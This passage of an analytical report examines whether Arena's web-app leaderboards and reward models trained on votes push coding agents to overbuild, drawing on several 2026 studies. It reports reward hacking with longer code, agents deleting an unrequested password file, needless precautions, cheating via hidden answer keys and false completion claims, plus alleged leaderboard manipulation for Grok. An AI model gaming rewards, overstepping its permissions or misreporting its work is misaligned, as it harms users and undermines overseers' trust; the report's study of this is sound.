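| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

The figures for May 2025 are estimates. The Next Web reported that Arena had raised $250 million in total after the January round, which leaves $100 million for the earlier one, and LMArena described its $1.7 billion valuation as nearly triple the one in May. Annualised revenue projects a short period's revenue over a full year, so an annualised $100 million means about $8.3 million a month.

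Arena charges customers by usage, and Sacra lists evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts as the revenue drivers. Sacra infers from Arena's fast growth that early revenue came mainly from a few large customers, both leading AI developers and big companies. If so, Arena depends heavily on companies whose models it ranks.

In *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a March 2026 podcast episode, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The episode's description calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers". None of the three is among the investors named in the January or October announcements, so "backers" probably means customers. Indirect ties are still possible, since venture capital firms often invest in several AI companies.

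Arena says it is neutral. When it launched the paid service as LMArena, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, without preferential treatment, and to keep the leaderboard free. It also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. The voting method offers some protection against bias, since voters don't know which model built which app and Arena can't easily tell them whom to favour. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because a developer gains little from advertising a rank that people think is for sale.

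Arena decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard and how many variants a developer may test. Because Arena now charges by usage, the limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed could reduce its revenue. Developers were testing many variants before Arena had a paid service, so revenue can't explain why the practice began, but it gives Arena a reason to keep allowing it.

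Scale AI has a similar conflict. Its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, ranks models by the votes of unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Scale launched it about two months after the reports that contractors on its platform had worked to raise Grok's rank on LMArena's leaderboard.

A more charitable interpretation of Arena's revenue is that developers are paying for information they need. Fixed benchmarks become less useful once models have learned to do well on them, while Arena gives developers a steady supply of new requests and reactions from real users. A company that pays to learn why its apps lose is doing ordinary customer research, and its improved model still has to win votes from people who don't know which model they are judging.

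Both readings are plausible, and there is no public evidence that Arena has raised a paying customer's score. But the dispute over neutrality matters less for overbuilding than for fairness. Even a completely neutral leaderboard would pass voters' tastes on to developers, and a paid service that explains those tastes in detail would help developers follow them more closely.

IT之家 reports that Arena has added an alignment ranking, which checks, among other things, whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for and whether it falsely claims to have finished a task. Deleting a file without being asked is a different fault from adding an unrequested colour theme, but a developer that also trained for this ranking might produce a model that keeps more closely to its instructions.

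### The weight developers give to votes

No developer has published how much weight it gives to arena votes, or to reward models trained on them, compared with automated tests and other signals. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strongly the leaderboards influence the code that models write.

A simplified example shows why the weight matters. Suppose a developer trains a model with the reward

$$R = (1 - w)\,T + w\,P,$$

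where $T$ is the share of automatic tests that an app passes, $P$ is a reward model's prediction of how much voters will like it, from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on that prediction. A plain app passes every test and has a $P$ of 0.40. An elaborate one has a bug, so it passes 95% of the tests, but its $P$ is 0.60. The elaborate app earns the higher reward whenever $w$ is above 0.2. At $w = 0.1$ the plain app wins, with 0.94 against 0.915.

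If the elaborate app had no bug, both apps would pass every test, and any weight on votes above zero would favour the elaborate one. Ordinary tests check whether the requested features work and rarely fail a program for having extra ones. Even a small weight on votes could therefore reward extras, unless the developer also penalised unnecessary code or had a reviewer check each app against the request.

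## What training on preference scores does to the code

A model writes too many apps during training for human voters to grade them all. In one short experiment by Arena and Carnegie Mellon University, a small model wrote about 107,000. Developers therefore use automatic judges, and the habits a model learns depend on what the judge is shown.

### From a vote to a training signal

Votes can train such a judge directly. Each decided battle supplies a request $x$, a winning app $y_w$ and a losing app $y_l$. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, gives each app a score $r$. Its training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the votes:

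$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

As in AutoEval, the function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. If the reward model scores the winner 0.9 and the loser 0.5, the predicted chance of the actual result is 60% and the loss is 0.51. If the scores are reversed, the chance is 40% and the loss is 0.91. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a larger adjustment when the predicted chance of the actual result was lower.

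The training loss doesn't account for why voters preferred a response, so any property more common in winners than in losers helps to reduce it. Suppose voters like apps with more features, and those apps need more code. A reward model that takes only the code as input can then reduce its loss by scoring longer programs higher, even though voters weren't judging length.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several apps for the same request and the reward model scores each one. A common method then computes a push for each app $i$:

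$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores. Training makes apps with a positive $A_i$ more likely and apps with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Because of the division by $s$, even a small difference in scores can have a large effect. If eight apps differ only in length, and the reward model scores the longer ones a hundredth of a point higher, they get the same $A_i$ as they would if the difference were a whole point.

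Among the apps that people voted on, longer ones may have had more useful features, but a model in training can raise its score by adding length alone. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without getting better at what it is supposed to measure.

### How static judges rewarded longer code

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this happening with web pages. The judges were language models that scored each page against a checklist and did not learn from Arena votes. The team compared their scores with human ratings.

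The static judge received screenshots of the page and its source code, and scored each checklist item from 0 to 10. The checklists averaged 25.9 items across 671 web development tasks. About 38% of the items concerned whether features worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

Its rankings of eight models correlated with the human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on which model did the judging, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual battles. The researchers do not explain how they counted ties, which may account for agreement below one half. The difference still matters for training, because a ranking of models can be right despite many errors on single apps, as with AutoEval, but in reinforcement learning each app's score affects what the model learns.

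A static judge cannot click on anything, and its standard instructions included the line "Dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code." It has to decide whether a chess game handles captures by reading the capture function, and a long function with sensible names may convince it even if the function never runs. People have the same difficulty when they read code. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two photo gallery programs whose code looked reasonable, although only one produced a working page.

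The Qwen team then used three judges as rewards in reinforcement learning, two static and one interactive. The static judges were called "visual" and "hybrid", names which suggest that the first relied on screenshots and the second combined them with code. With the static judges, the models learned to write ever longer CSS and JavaScript (the code for a page's styling and behaviour) to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

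Wang and colleagues show the growth in a chart but give no figure for it in their text. They also do not say which judge produced the test scores. If it was the interactive one, the model trained with that judge had an advantage.

The researchers tried giving the static judge stricter instructions to check actual results and not just the presence of code. Scores fell, but the ranking of the eight models did not change. The researchers don't report whether the stricter instructions would have stopped the code from growing in training.

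### How the interactive judge works

The interactive judge first has a planning model read the request and a description of the page, including its buttons and the keys it responds to, and write a complete list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A program then carries out those actions in a real browser and records what happens. Finally, a judging model compares frames from the recording with a checklist and gives a score.

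Planning every action at once takes less compute than having an agent look at the page after each click. It also prevents small mistakes from building up, though the planner can't adjust the plan if the page does something unexpected.

Wang and colleagues say that models can't exploit this judge through length because its reward comes from how the page behaves and not from its source code. But the judging model also receives the source code, so unused code could still raise the score. More likely, length doesn't help because the recording shows when a page does less than its code suggests.

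The team also tested the interactive judge by using it to train an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model wrote four answers to each request, and the team trained it on the ones the judge ranked highest. Its score on the team's own human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its score on QwenWebBench, an automatic test, rose from 1509 to 1545, equivalent to winning about 55% of battles against the earlier version.

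These gains are weaker evidence for interactive judging than they look. They come from a separate experiment, not from the reinforcement learning run in which code length stayed stable. The paper does not report results for a static judge picking the best of the four answers, so some of the gain may come from choosing among four answers by any reasonable method. It also does not explain the scale of the human evaluation or give the number of raters.

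The automatic test used the interactive judge itself. When the researchers repeated parts of the test, the scores had standard deviations of up to about 11 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the 36-point gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In the same paper, the Qwen team found that annotators agreed with each other more when they had a checklist, partly because it made them less likely to favour impressive but broken pages. The paper does not report how often annotators favoured such pages without a checklist. Arena's voters have no checklist, so a reward model trained on their votes may learn to favour these pages too.

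The team built the interactive judge into the training of its larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which ranked fourth on Code Arena at its release, behind only Claude models. A developer can therefore use such a judge and still do well with voters, but it's unclear how much the judge contributed because the team changed many other things in training. Wang and colleagues write that current judges have trouble measuring "polish", such as smooth animation and a comfortable layout, which voters notice at once.

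### Two rewards from the same voters

*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, by Chi and colleagues, comes closer to showing what Arena votes do to code, because its reward models learned from Code Arena votes. The researchers trained one reward model on the apps' code and another on recordings of the apps in use, then used each to train the same small model.

The reward models were trained on 20,160 earlier votes and tested on 6,858 votes from July 2026. Ties and apps that failed to build were left out. The apps in the test set were large, with a median of 1,540 lines of code in 14 files.

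To make the recordings, the researchers tried three ways of using an app for up to 30 actions. In the most expensive, an AI agent looked at the screen after every action. In a cheaper one, the agent planned all its actions in advance. In the cheapest, a simple program clicked at random on visible buttons, links and text boxes.

The recordings made little difference to how well reward models predicted votes. Chi and colleagues report 70.2% accuracy with code and recordings and 68.2% with code alone in one place, and 70.8% and 69.7% in another. The first pair probably comes from reward models that received only the app's main file, and the second from models that received all its code. The best recordings alone gave 69.0%.

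For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the random clicks to save money. In a side experiment, a reward model given only recordings of those clicks predicted votes correctly about 68% of the time, which was, if anything, slightly worse than the code-based reward model.

The model they trained was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. It wrote eight apps for each of about 14,000 requests. The researchers excluded games because random clicks rarely play a game properly. As the reward models had never seen a broken app, both versions of the training included fixed penalties for apps that failed to build or display. The researchers then tested the two trained models on 600 requests:

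| | Trained on the code-based reward | Trained on the interaction-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that built successfully | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| Amount of code | Baseline for comparison | 35.7% less |
| Quality of the apps | Comparable | Comparable |

The difference in successful builds is about three and a half times its standard error, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers trained each version only once, and a second run might have given a different gap.

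Shorter code may explain most of the improvement. If every line had the same small chance of breaking the build, a program 35.7% shorter would build 87.5% of the time instead of 81.3%. That is close to the 88.5% in the experiment, though real errors aren't spread so evenly across lines.

### Less code or less growth

Chi and colleagues describe the 35.7% in two ways that are not equivalent. In the abstract and the section on training, they write that the interaction-based reward led to 35.7% less code than the code-based one. In the introduction, they write that it reduced the growth of the code by 35.7%. In a hypothetical example where the untrained model writes 1,000 lines and training on the code-based reward raises this to 2,000, the model trained on the interaction-based reward would write 1,286 lines under the first description and 1,643 under the second.

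The first description is probably right, because it appears twice and is more specific. Neither description includes how much code the untrained model wrote, so the interaction-based reward could have shortened the model's code, left its length about the same, or only slowed its growth. The comparison with the untrained model matters most for overbuilding, because a model that writes a third less than a very wordy one may still write more than it did before training.

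Training on the code-based reward model, which learned only from votes and code, produced longer programs than training on recordings. One explanation is that longer programs tended to win the original votes, so the reward model learned to favour length. If so, the extra length probably came with something voters could see, since they rarely read the code. But the difference in length could also have come from the interaction-based reward favouring simpler apps, and the researchers do not report how often the longer app won.

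### The gain of 6.7 points

The abstract also reports that the model trained on the interaction-based reward had a win rate 6.7 points higher than the untrained model. This figure comes from an automatic judge that Arena had calibrated to its own users' votes, not from new votes, and it covers only apps that built and displayed successfully.

If the untrained model's win rate is taken as 50%, a win rate of 56.7% corresponds to a gain of about 47 points on the 400-point scale. Chi and colleagues estimate the gain at more than 50 points, based on Arena's internal calibration. Either would be a useful improvement on the WebDev board, but the automatic judge may share some biases with the reward model, because both draw on votes from the same site.

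The researchers argue that the figure understates the benefit because it ignores the improvement in successful builds. That holds if the trained model's apps build more often than the untrained model's. The improvement from 81.3% to 88.5% doesn't show whether they do, because it is a comparison with the model trained on code, not the untrained model.

Chi and colleagues report that the two trained models built apps of comparable quality, although one wrote about a third less code than the other. This suggests that much of the extra code did little that the judge could detect.

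### What an interactive judge can miss

Using an app doesn't reveal all its faults. Chi and colleagues tested this on 222 versions of games, with 412 requirements that people had checked by hand. A strong AI agent that played the games recognised 71.1% of the broken requirements, while an agent that only inspected the code recognised 63.0%. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark for automatic judges of web apps, an agent that operated the apps did worse than the best static judges because it made errors in planning and carrying out its actions.

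Another weakness of random clicking is that it favours elaborate apps. Suppose an app has 10 buttons and the program makes 30 random clicks. The chance that it never clicks a particular button is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the app has 60 buttons, the chance is $(59/60)^{30}$, or about 60%. So the program is much more likely to miss a broken extra feature in a crowded app than a broken main feature in a simple one. An agent that looks at the screen and chooses what to test would probably do better, but it costs more to run.

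### Two chess apps and three graders

An invented example shows which kinds of extra code each judge would reward. A user again asks for "a basic chess game", and a model in training writes a plain 400-line game that works. It also writes two 1,500-line versions. One, the padded app, looks and plays exactly like the plain game but contains 1,100 lines that never run, such as styles for screens that don't exist and a chess clock that the page never displays. The other, the featured app, has a working clock, a list of past moves, colour themes and a computer opponent, none of which the user asked for.

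Suppose voters can't tell the padded app from the plain one, and 60% of them prefer the featured app to the plain one. A reward model that had learned this from recordings of the apps would score the featured app 0.4 above the other two, because a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. A static judge that reads the code sees a clock in both longer apps and scores both above the plain one. With the plain app's score set to zero, the scores and the resulting pushes $A_i$ would be:

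| App | Static judge's score | Push in training | Interactive judge's score | Push in training | Votes against the plain app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.71 | – |
| Padded | 0.4 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.71 | 50% |
| Featured | 0.6 | +1.07 | 0.4 | +1.41 | 60% |

The model learns to write more of both kinds of extra code when trained with the static judge, but it learns to avoid padding when trained with the interactive judge, because that judge scores the padded app no higher than the plain one.

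However, the push toward the featured app rises from 1.07 to 1.41. Once padding earns no reward, the unrequested features are the only remaining difference between the apps, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. In this example, training with the interactive judge makes the code tidier but still teaches the model to overbuild.

As with choosing among private variants, whether training pushes code toward or away from extras depends on whether voters like them. A reward model also receives the user's request, so it could learn to mark down extras when a user asks for something simple, if voters do too.

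A checklist would leave out an unrequested clock, but it can still include other features the user didn't request. The Qwen team's interactive judge uses a checklist, and it would give the app with the clock little extra credit unless the clock made the page look better or easier to use. The team's checklists for its static judge averaged about 26 items, and an eight-word request can't supply that many. If the model that fills in the rest adds "shows a list of past moves", the plain chess game will lose points for lacking a feature the user never mentioned.

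Neither study tested whether users had asked for the features they could see. The Qwen team measured code length and page quality, and Chi and colleagues measured length, successful builds and predicted preference. Their results support the claim that judging an app in use reduces the reward for padding, but don't show whether training on votes also adds more unrequested features.

Chi and colleagues have published much of the data needed to check this. Their public release has 6,390 battles, each with the request, both apps and the vote. The median request in the full set is 68 words, compared with about eight on WebDev Arena, so many requests should be specific enough for a reader to tell the features the user wanted from the extras. By the sample-size formula that Lee applied to BigCodeArena, 6,390 votes could be enough to detect a preference for the app with more extras even if it won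 only about 52% of the time. That figure would be higher after accounting for other differences between the apps.

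## Do arena rankings make coding agents overbuild?

Web app leaderboards can make coding agents overbuild only if three things are true. Voters have to favour apps that contain more than the user asked for. Developers have to choose or train their models by those votes enough to change what the models write. And the habit has to carry over from building new web apps from short requests to making everyday changes in existing programs. If any of these is false, agents may still overbuild, but for other reasons.

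### Voters, developers and everyday code

The evidence is strongest that developers care about the votes. They advertise their ranks, test unreleased models on the boards and pay for analyses of the votes, and xAI reportedly had contractors work on raising its rank. Training on votes can also raise a rank. On 2 October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes and on rewards from explicit checklists, and that the model had reached second place on the live text-to-image board. The checklists may explain part of that result, and it may not hold for code. The closest result for web apps, from Chi and colleagues, relies on an automatic judge rather than new votes.

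The evidence about voters is weaker, because none of the studies of votes counted how often an app with unrequested features beat one without them. Code grew longer under static judges, but that doesn't show what voters prefer, because voters rarely read code.

The idea that agents carry habits from app battles over to existing programs has the least evidence. If a programmer asked for a "mark as paid" button on an invoice page, an agent that had learned from app battles that fuller apps are better might also add bulk marking, an animated confirmation and a settings panel. This could happen because the same model builds new apps and edits existing ones, and a habit rewarded in one task can show up in the other.

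However, a model can learn to behave differently in different settings. In an existing project, it can judge how much to build from hints such as the wording of the ticket, the style of the surrounding code and the size of earlier changes. Developers can also train a model on repository work with rewards that don't depend on votes, which might undo a habit of overbuilding it learned from web apps.

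Chi and colleagues could test this with their small model and the two copies they trained on rewards learned from Code Arena votes. They could ask all three to make the same few hundred small changes to existing programs, then count the unrequested additions in each diff. If both trained copies added more than the original, the tendency to overbuild would have carried over to small edits. If only the copy trained on the code-based reward added more, the more likely cause would be a judge that reads code.

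### The case for the claim

Ordinary tests rarely penalise extras, so even a small weight on voters' tastes could favour such additions in release after release. The companies at the top of the web app board also sell coding agents, so whatever a model learns for the board goes into the product that programmers use.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which overengineering was a leading reason for developers to revert code that agents had written, and other work in which developers disliked excessive edits and unrequested changes. It also cites documents from Anthropic and OpenAI for the point that surplus checks and protective code cost money and bring in unrelated edits, so the companies that build the agents know about the problem.

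All of this makes the claim plausible, but the claim would look just as plausible if agents overbuilt for some other reason and the leaderboards merely didn't rank them lower for it.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet led WebDev Arena in early 2025, winning 76% of its battles on average, according to Arena. On the 400-point scale, that is a lead of about 200 points over an average opponent. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, third. If programmers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than they asked in their own projects, it would be easy to mistake the order of events and conclude that the leaderboard caused this behavior.

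Any tendency of Anthropic's models to build elaborate apps is unlikely to have come from WebDev Arena's votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the board existed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, two months after the board opened, which left very little time for its votes to influence the model. Anthropic's models therefore reached the top two places with little or no training on the board's votes. The tendency could still have come from similar votes, such as those in chat battles or comparisons by Anthropic's own raters.

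The leaderboard could have spread overbuilding without creating it. The contractors who reportedly worked for xAI were trying to beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and anyone who studies a rival's winning apps in order to beat them is likely to copy their features, including the unnecessary ones.

Claude's lead may also have had little to do with extras. In Arena's analysis of the apps that failed to run, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the main source of buggy code and failed installations. Against opponents like that, a model could win a large share of its battles just by producing apps that started.

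### What agents add when nobody asked

Several tests from 2026 measure unrequested work in conditions closer to everyday programming. None of them traces it to arena votes, but the kind of extra work they find hints at its causes.

ParanoiaEval is about needless precautions, such as extra tests, backups of files that a script can recreate, and code that guards against failures that can't happen. Luo and colleagues started with 18,922 real sessions of developers using coding agents and picked out 5,574 stretches in which an agent took more precautions than the available evidence justified. They identified 44 recurring situations in these stretches and used them to build 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects.

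The two tasks in a pair differ by a single fact. For example, the project in one version might show that an automatic system runs the whole test suite on every change, so the agent doesn't need to run it again. In the other version, that fact is missing or reversed. The researchers always worded the fact as a statement about the project, never as an order such as "do not add checks", because they wanted to see whether agents would draw the conclusion themselves.

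One study ran eight models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 9,600 runs. Agents took needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the set-up, even though the fact that made those precautions needless was in plain view. Models that completed more tasks were not more restrained. Leaving out instructions on how much checking was enough raised the rate by as much as 68.7 percentage points. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, this behaviour lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

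This is overbuilding, but the theory about votes doesn't explain it well. A person trying out a web app can't see a backup file or a second run of the test suite, so agents are unlikely to have learned to add them from votes on apps. Protective code is a partial exception, because it can prevent crashes, and apps that crash tend to lose.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a riskier kind of excess, in which agents take actions the user did not authorise, such as deleting files or changing settings that the user never mentioned. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the paper destroyed the password file.

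The researchers' original prompts included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. With that paragraph, Claude Code never overstepped. When they removed only that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. The reported p-value of $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ matches a paired test in which 13 scenarios changed for the worse and none for the better ($2 \times 0.5^{13}$). Thirteen is 17.1% of 76, so the comparison probably covered about 76 scenarios. The result is strong evidence that the paragraph mattered, but with a sample of that size, the true rate without it could be anywhere from about 10% to 27%.

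So an agent can keep to a written limit, but requests on web app boards rarely contain one, and neither do many requests at work. Some overbuilding may therefore come from agents guessing at an unstated limit rather than from a learned tendency to add extras. The test counts only the cases where an agent did too much, so it can't show whether the guesses lean toward too much or too little.

The problems that app voters don't have to deal with show up most clearly in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), where agents write a program and then repeatedly extend their own code over three to eight stages. One program starts as a search tool for Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, later needs a more powerful kind of search, and ends by supporting three more languages. The agent sees only what the program should do at each stage, and the researchers carry its code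 forward without repairing it.

Their measure of verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. A second measure, erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few overgrown functions. A function's weight is the number of separate paths through it times the square root of its length, and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths weighs 200. If the rest of the program is eight 16-line functions with five paths each, they weigh 160 together, and erosion is $200/360$, or about 56%.

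Verbosity rose over the stages in 75.5% of runs, and erosion rose in 77%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects. Human projects got worse less often and by smaller amounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on correctness, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

Instructions about quality cut the code's initial verbosity by up to about a third. The abstract gives the same limit for erosion, but the results section reports a cut of up to 62.3%. The code still worsened at the same rate as without the instructions, each stage cost 12.1% more on average, and correctness fell by 2.3 percentage points. The worsening therefore seems to come from how the models extend code.

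Verbose code doesn't necessarily include unrequested features, though, because a program can do exactly what the user asked in twice the lines it needs. The programs in this test also run from the command line or answer requests from other programs. They have no pages to look at, so a taste for colourful apps can't directly explain the results.

### Restraint in a test of judgment

Few benchmarks reward an agent for leaving something out, but Surge AI's *sudo L7* sometimes does (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026). Experienced engineers wrote its 60 tasks, mostly in private company codebases, with short, deliberately vague requests such as "Make this faster". Each task has a hidden list of criteria, and an AI grader reads the agent's work and runs it. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes.

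The researchers test two sides of good judgment, with hazard cases that reward an agent for raising a danger the request left out and restraint cases that reward it for doing only what is needed. The criteria give more weight to hazards. An agent can fail 32 of the 60 tasks on criteria for questioning assumptions and pointing out unstated risks. It can fail only seven on criteria for practical judgment, which covers reusing what exists and avoiding needless complexity, although some criteria under other labels may also penalize excess.

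On the board of 13 November 2026, the three best models were Claude Fable 5.2 (52.2% of attempts passed), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (50.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (46.1%). The same three led the WebDev board the following week. This would be surprising if pleasing app voters had ruined a model's engineering judgment. It is much weaker evidence about overbuilding in particular, since a model could add needless code in most of the tasks and still pass.

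### Other places the habit could come from

Tests are the most obvious rival to votes, because developers reward coding models for passing them. Suppose a task has ten unusual ways to fail, each of which the hidden tests check in 2% of cases, and the model can guard against each with a few extra lines. Without any guards it will lose the reward in

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of cases. With all ten it loses none, and the extra lines cost it nothing. Training would then favour the guards even though each of them is useless 98% of the time. This predicts just the sort of needless precaution that ParanoiaEval found, in places where no voter looks. It does not predict colour themes, which no test asks for.

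Rewarding models for passing tests has had other side effects. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* connects training on checkable results with models that look for a hidden answer key or copy someone else's work. Cheating differs from overbuilding in that a cheating model often does less work than the user wanted, but both are to be expected if a model learns to get rewards in ways the grader overlooks.

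Training on rubrics, or grading checklists, would explain unrequested features better than training on tests. The tasks in sudo L7 have a median of 22 criteria for a request that may be a single sentence, and 7% of all criteria give extra credit for going beyond the request, for example by raising a real open question. Surge AI's researchers have used expert rubrics as training rewards in earlier work. A model in training doesn't see the rubric, but it can raise its score by adding features that might be listed. If it adds ten plausible extras that each have a one in ten chance of being on the rubric, it will earn one more item on average. On a list of 22 equally weighted items, that raises the score by about 4.5 percentage points.

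A rubric can also discourage overbuilding by including an item that fails needless additions. The effect depends on the rubric's items, and most developers keep their training rubrics private. Rubrics and votes could both reward a fuller app, so the finished code alone wouldn't show which of them led the model to build it.

The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different agent products, and it overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5% with every model they tried, while Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Whatever a model has learned from votes is the same in every product, so votes can't explain a difference of that size. In September 2026, Arena reported that across 21 combinations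 of model and agent software, the choice of software could change the cost considerably, even where success rates were similar.

Training could still matter, because different models in the same product differed by up to 15.9 percentage points. Those differences could come from votes, tests, rubrics or anything else the developers did differently.

Developers also pay people to compare answers in private. A paid rater who tries two apps for a few minutes sees what an Arena voter sees, and the Qwen team's remark about impressive but broken pages was about annotators, not the public. If raters and voters share a taste for elaborate apps, closing the public leaderboards would change little. AI judges may add to the problem. Arena reported in a post of 30 September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A company that uses its old model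 to grade its new one could therefore reinforce the old model's habits, including wordy code.

Pretraining data may also contribute to overbuilding. It contains tutorials, templates and large production systems, and a model that imitates them may structure a small script like a large system. Imitation of human projects can't fully explain overbuilding, because Orlanski and colleagues found that agents wrote much more verbose code than the humans in their comparison. But that human code is only part of what models train on, and recent training data also includes code by other models. The agents' faster decline was clearest against human changes from before 2024, which would fit with AI-written code having entered the human projects since then.

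All these causes could operate at once. To separate them, outsiders would have to compare copies of one model that differ in a single training reward, but only developers have the copies and the compute to do that with full-size models.

### Agent Mode and the alignment index

Arena also collects evidence that doesn't depend on battles. In Agent Mode, a user gives one agent a whole job, such as building a website, and works with it until the job is done (Arena, 2026). The site picks the model at random and doesn't reveal which one. Because the choice is random, users can't take harder jobs to one model and easier ones to another, so differences in how sessions turn out reflect the models.

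The original agent ranking combined five signals (Arena, 2026): whether the user confirmed that the task was done, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether corrections worked, how fast the agent recovered from failed commands, and how often it called tools that don't exist. The Arena index for coding of 22 November 2026, based on more than a million sessions, keeps versions of the first four. None of these signals measures unrequested work, so a user who dislikes it can lower a model's score only by complaining, correcting the agent or refusing to approve the result.

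Arena's description of these sessions gives mixed evidence on overbuilding. After seeing the first response, users take back control far more often than they give the agent more. This could be because the agent did too much or because its first attempt was wrong. When the opening request has several explicit parts, agents usually cover them all, and the typical fault is to leave one incomplete. This doesn't rule out overbuilding, because an agent can leave a requested part incomplete and still add things the user didn't want.

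The Arena Alignment Index, which dates from 8 October 2026, ranks 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It counts unauthorised actions, false claims of completion, and cases where a model attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. Arena defines an unauthorised action as one that goes beyond the user's request or permissions. This could cover a feature that nobody asked for, but Arena's help page does not make clear whether an extra settings panel would count.

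GPT-6.1 Sol led the index, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena's own summary names both, with xAI's Grok 4.7, among the highest-scoring models. In the same week, IT之家 had the two models in the opposite order on the WebDev board and on the general agent ranking, where a score is the improvement over an average model:

| Model | Alignment index | WebDev board | Agent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1st | 4th, 1755 ±15 | 6th, 11.72% ±3.05 |
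| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6th | 1st, 1813 ±15 | 1st, 15.53% ±4.63 |

This is weak evidence that the voters' favourite is the model more inclined to exceed its instructions. If the two rankings were unrelated, any given pair of models would still appear in opposite orders half the time. The gap of about 4 points between these two models in the agent ranking is also smaller than the margin of error. Sixth out of 27 is still a good result, and Opus 5.5 may have lost places for falsely claiming to have finished tasks rather than for doing too much.

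A comparison of all 27 models would be better but still hard to interpret. Arena says alignment is improving across generations, and newer models also generally do better on the WebDev board. The alignment and WebDev rankings could therefore agree overall even if training for votes made models less restrained within each generation.

Rankings of misbehaviour don't always agree with each other either. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tracks how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 78% for Grok, without giving the Grok version. Opus 5.5 led WebDev in October, so the voters' favourite cheated least on CheatBench. Grok 4.7, near the top of Arena's index, may belong to the family that did worst. Neither ranking counts unrequested features separately, as a test of overbuilding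 would need to.
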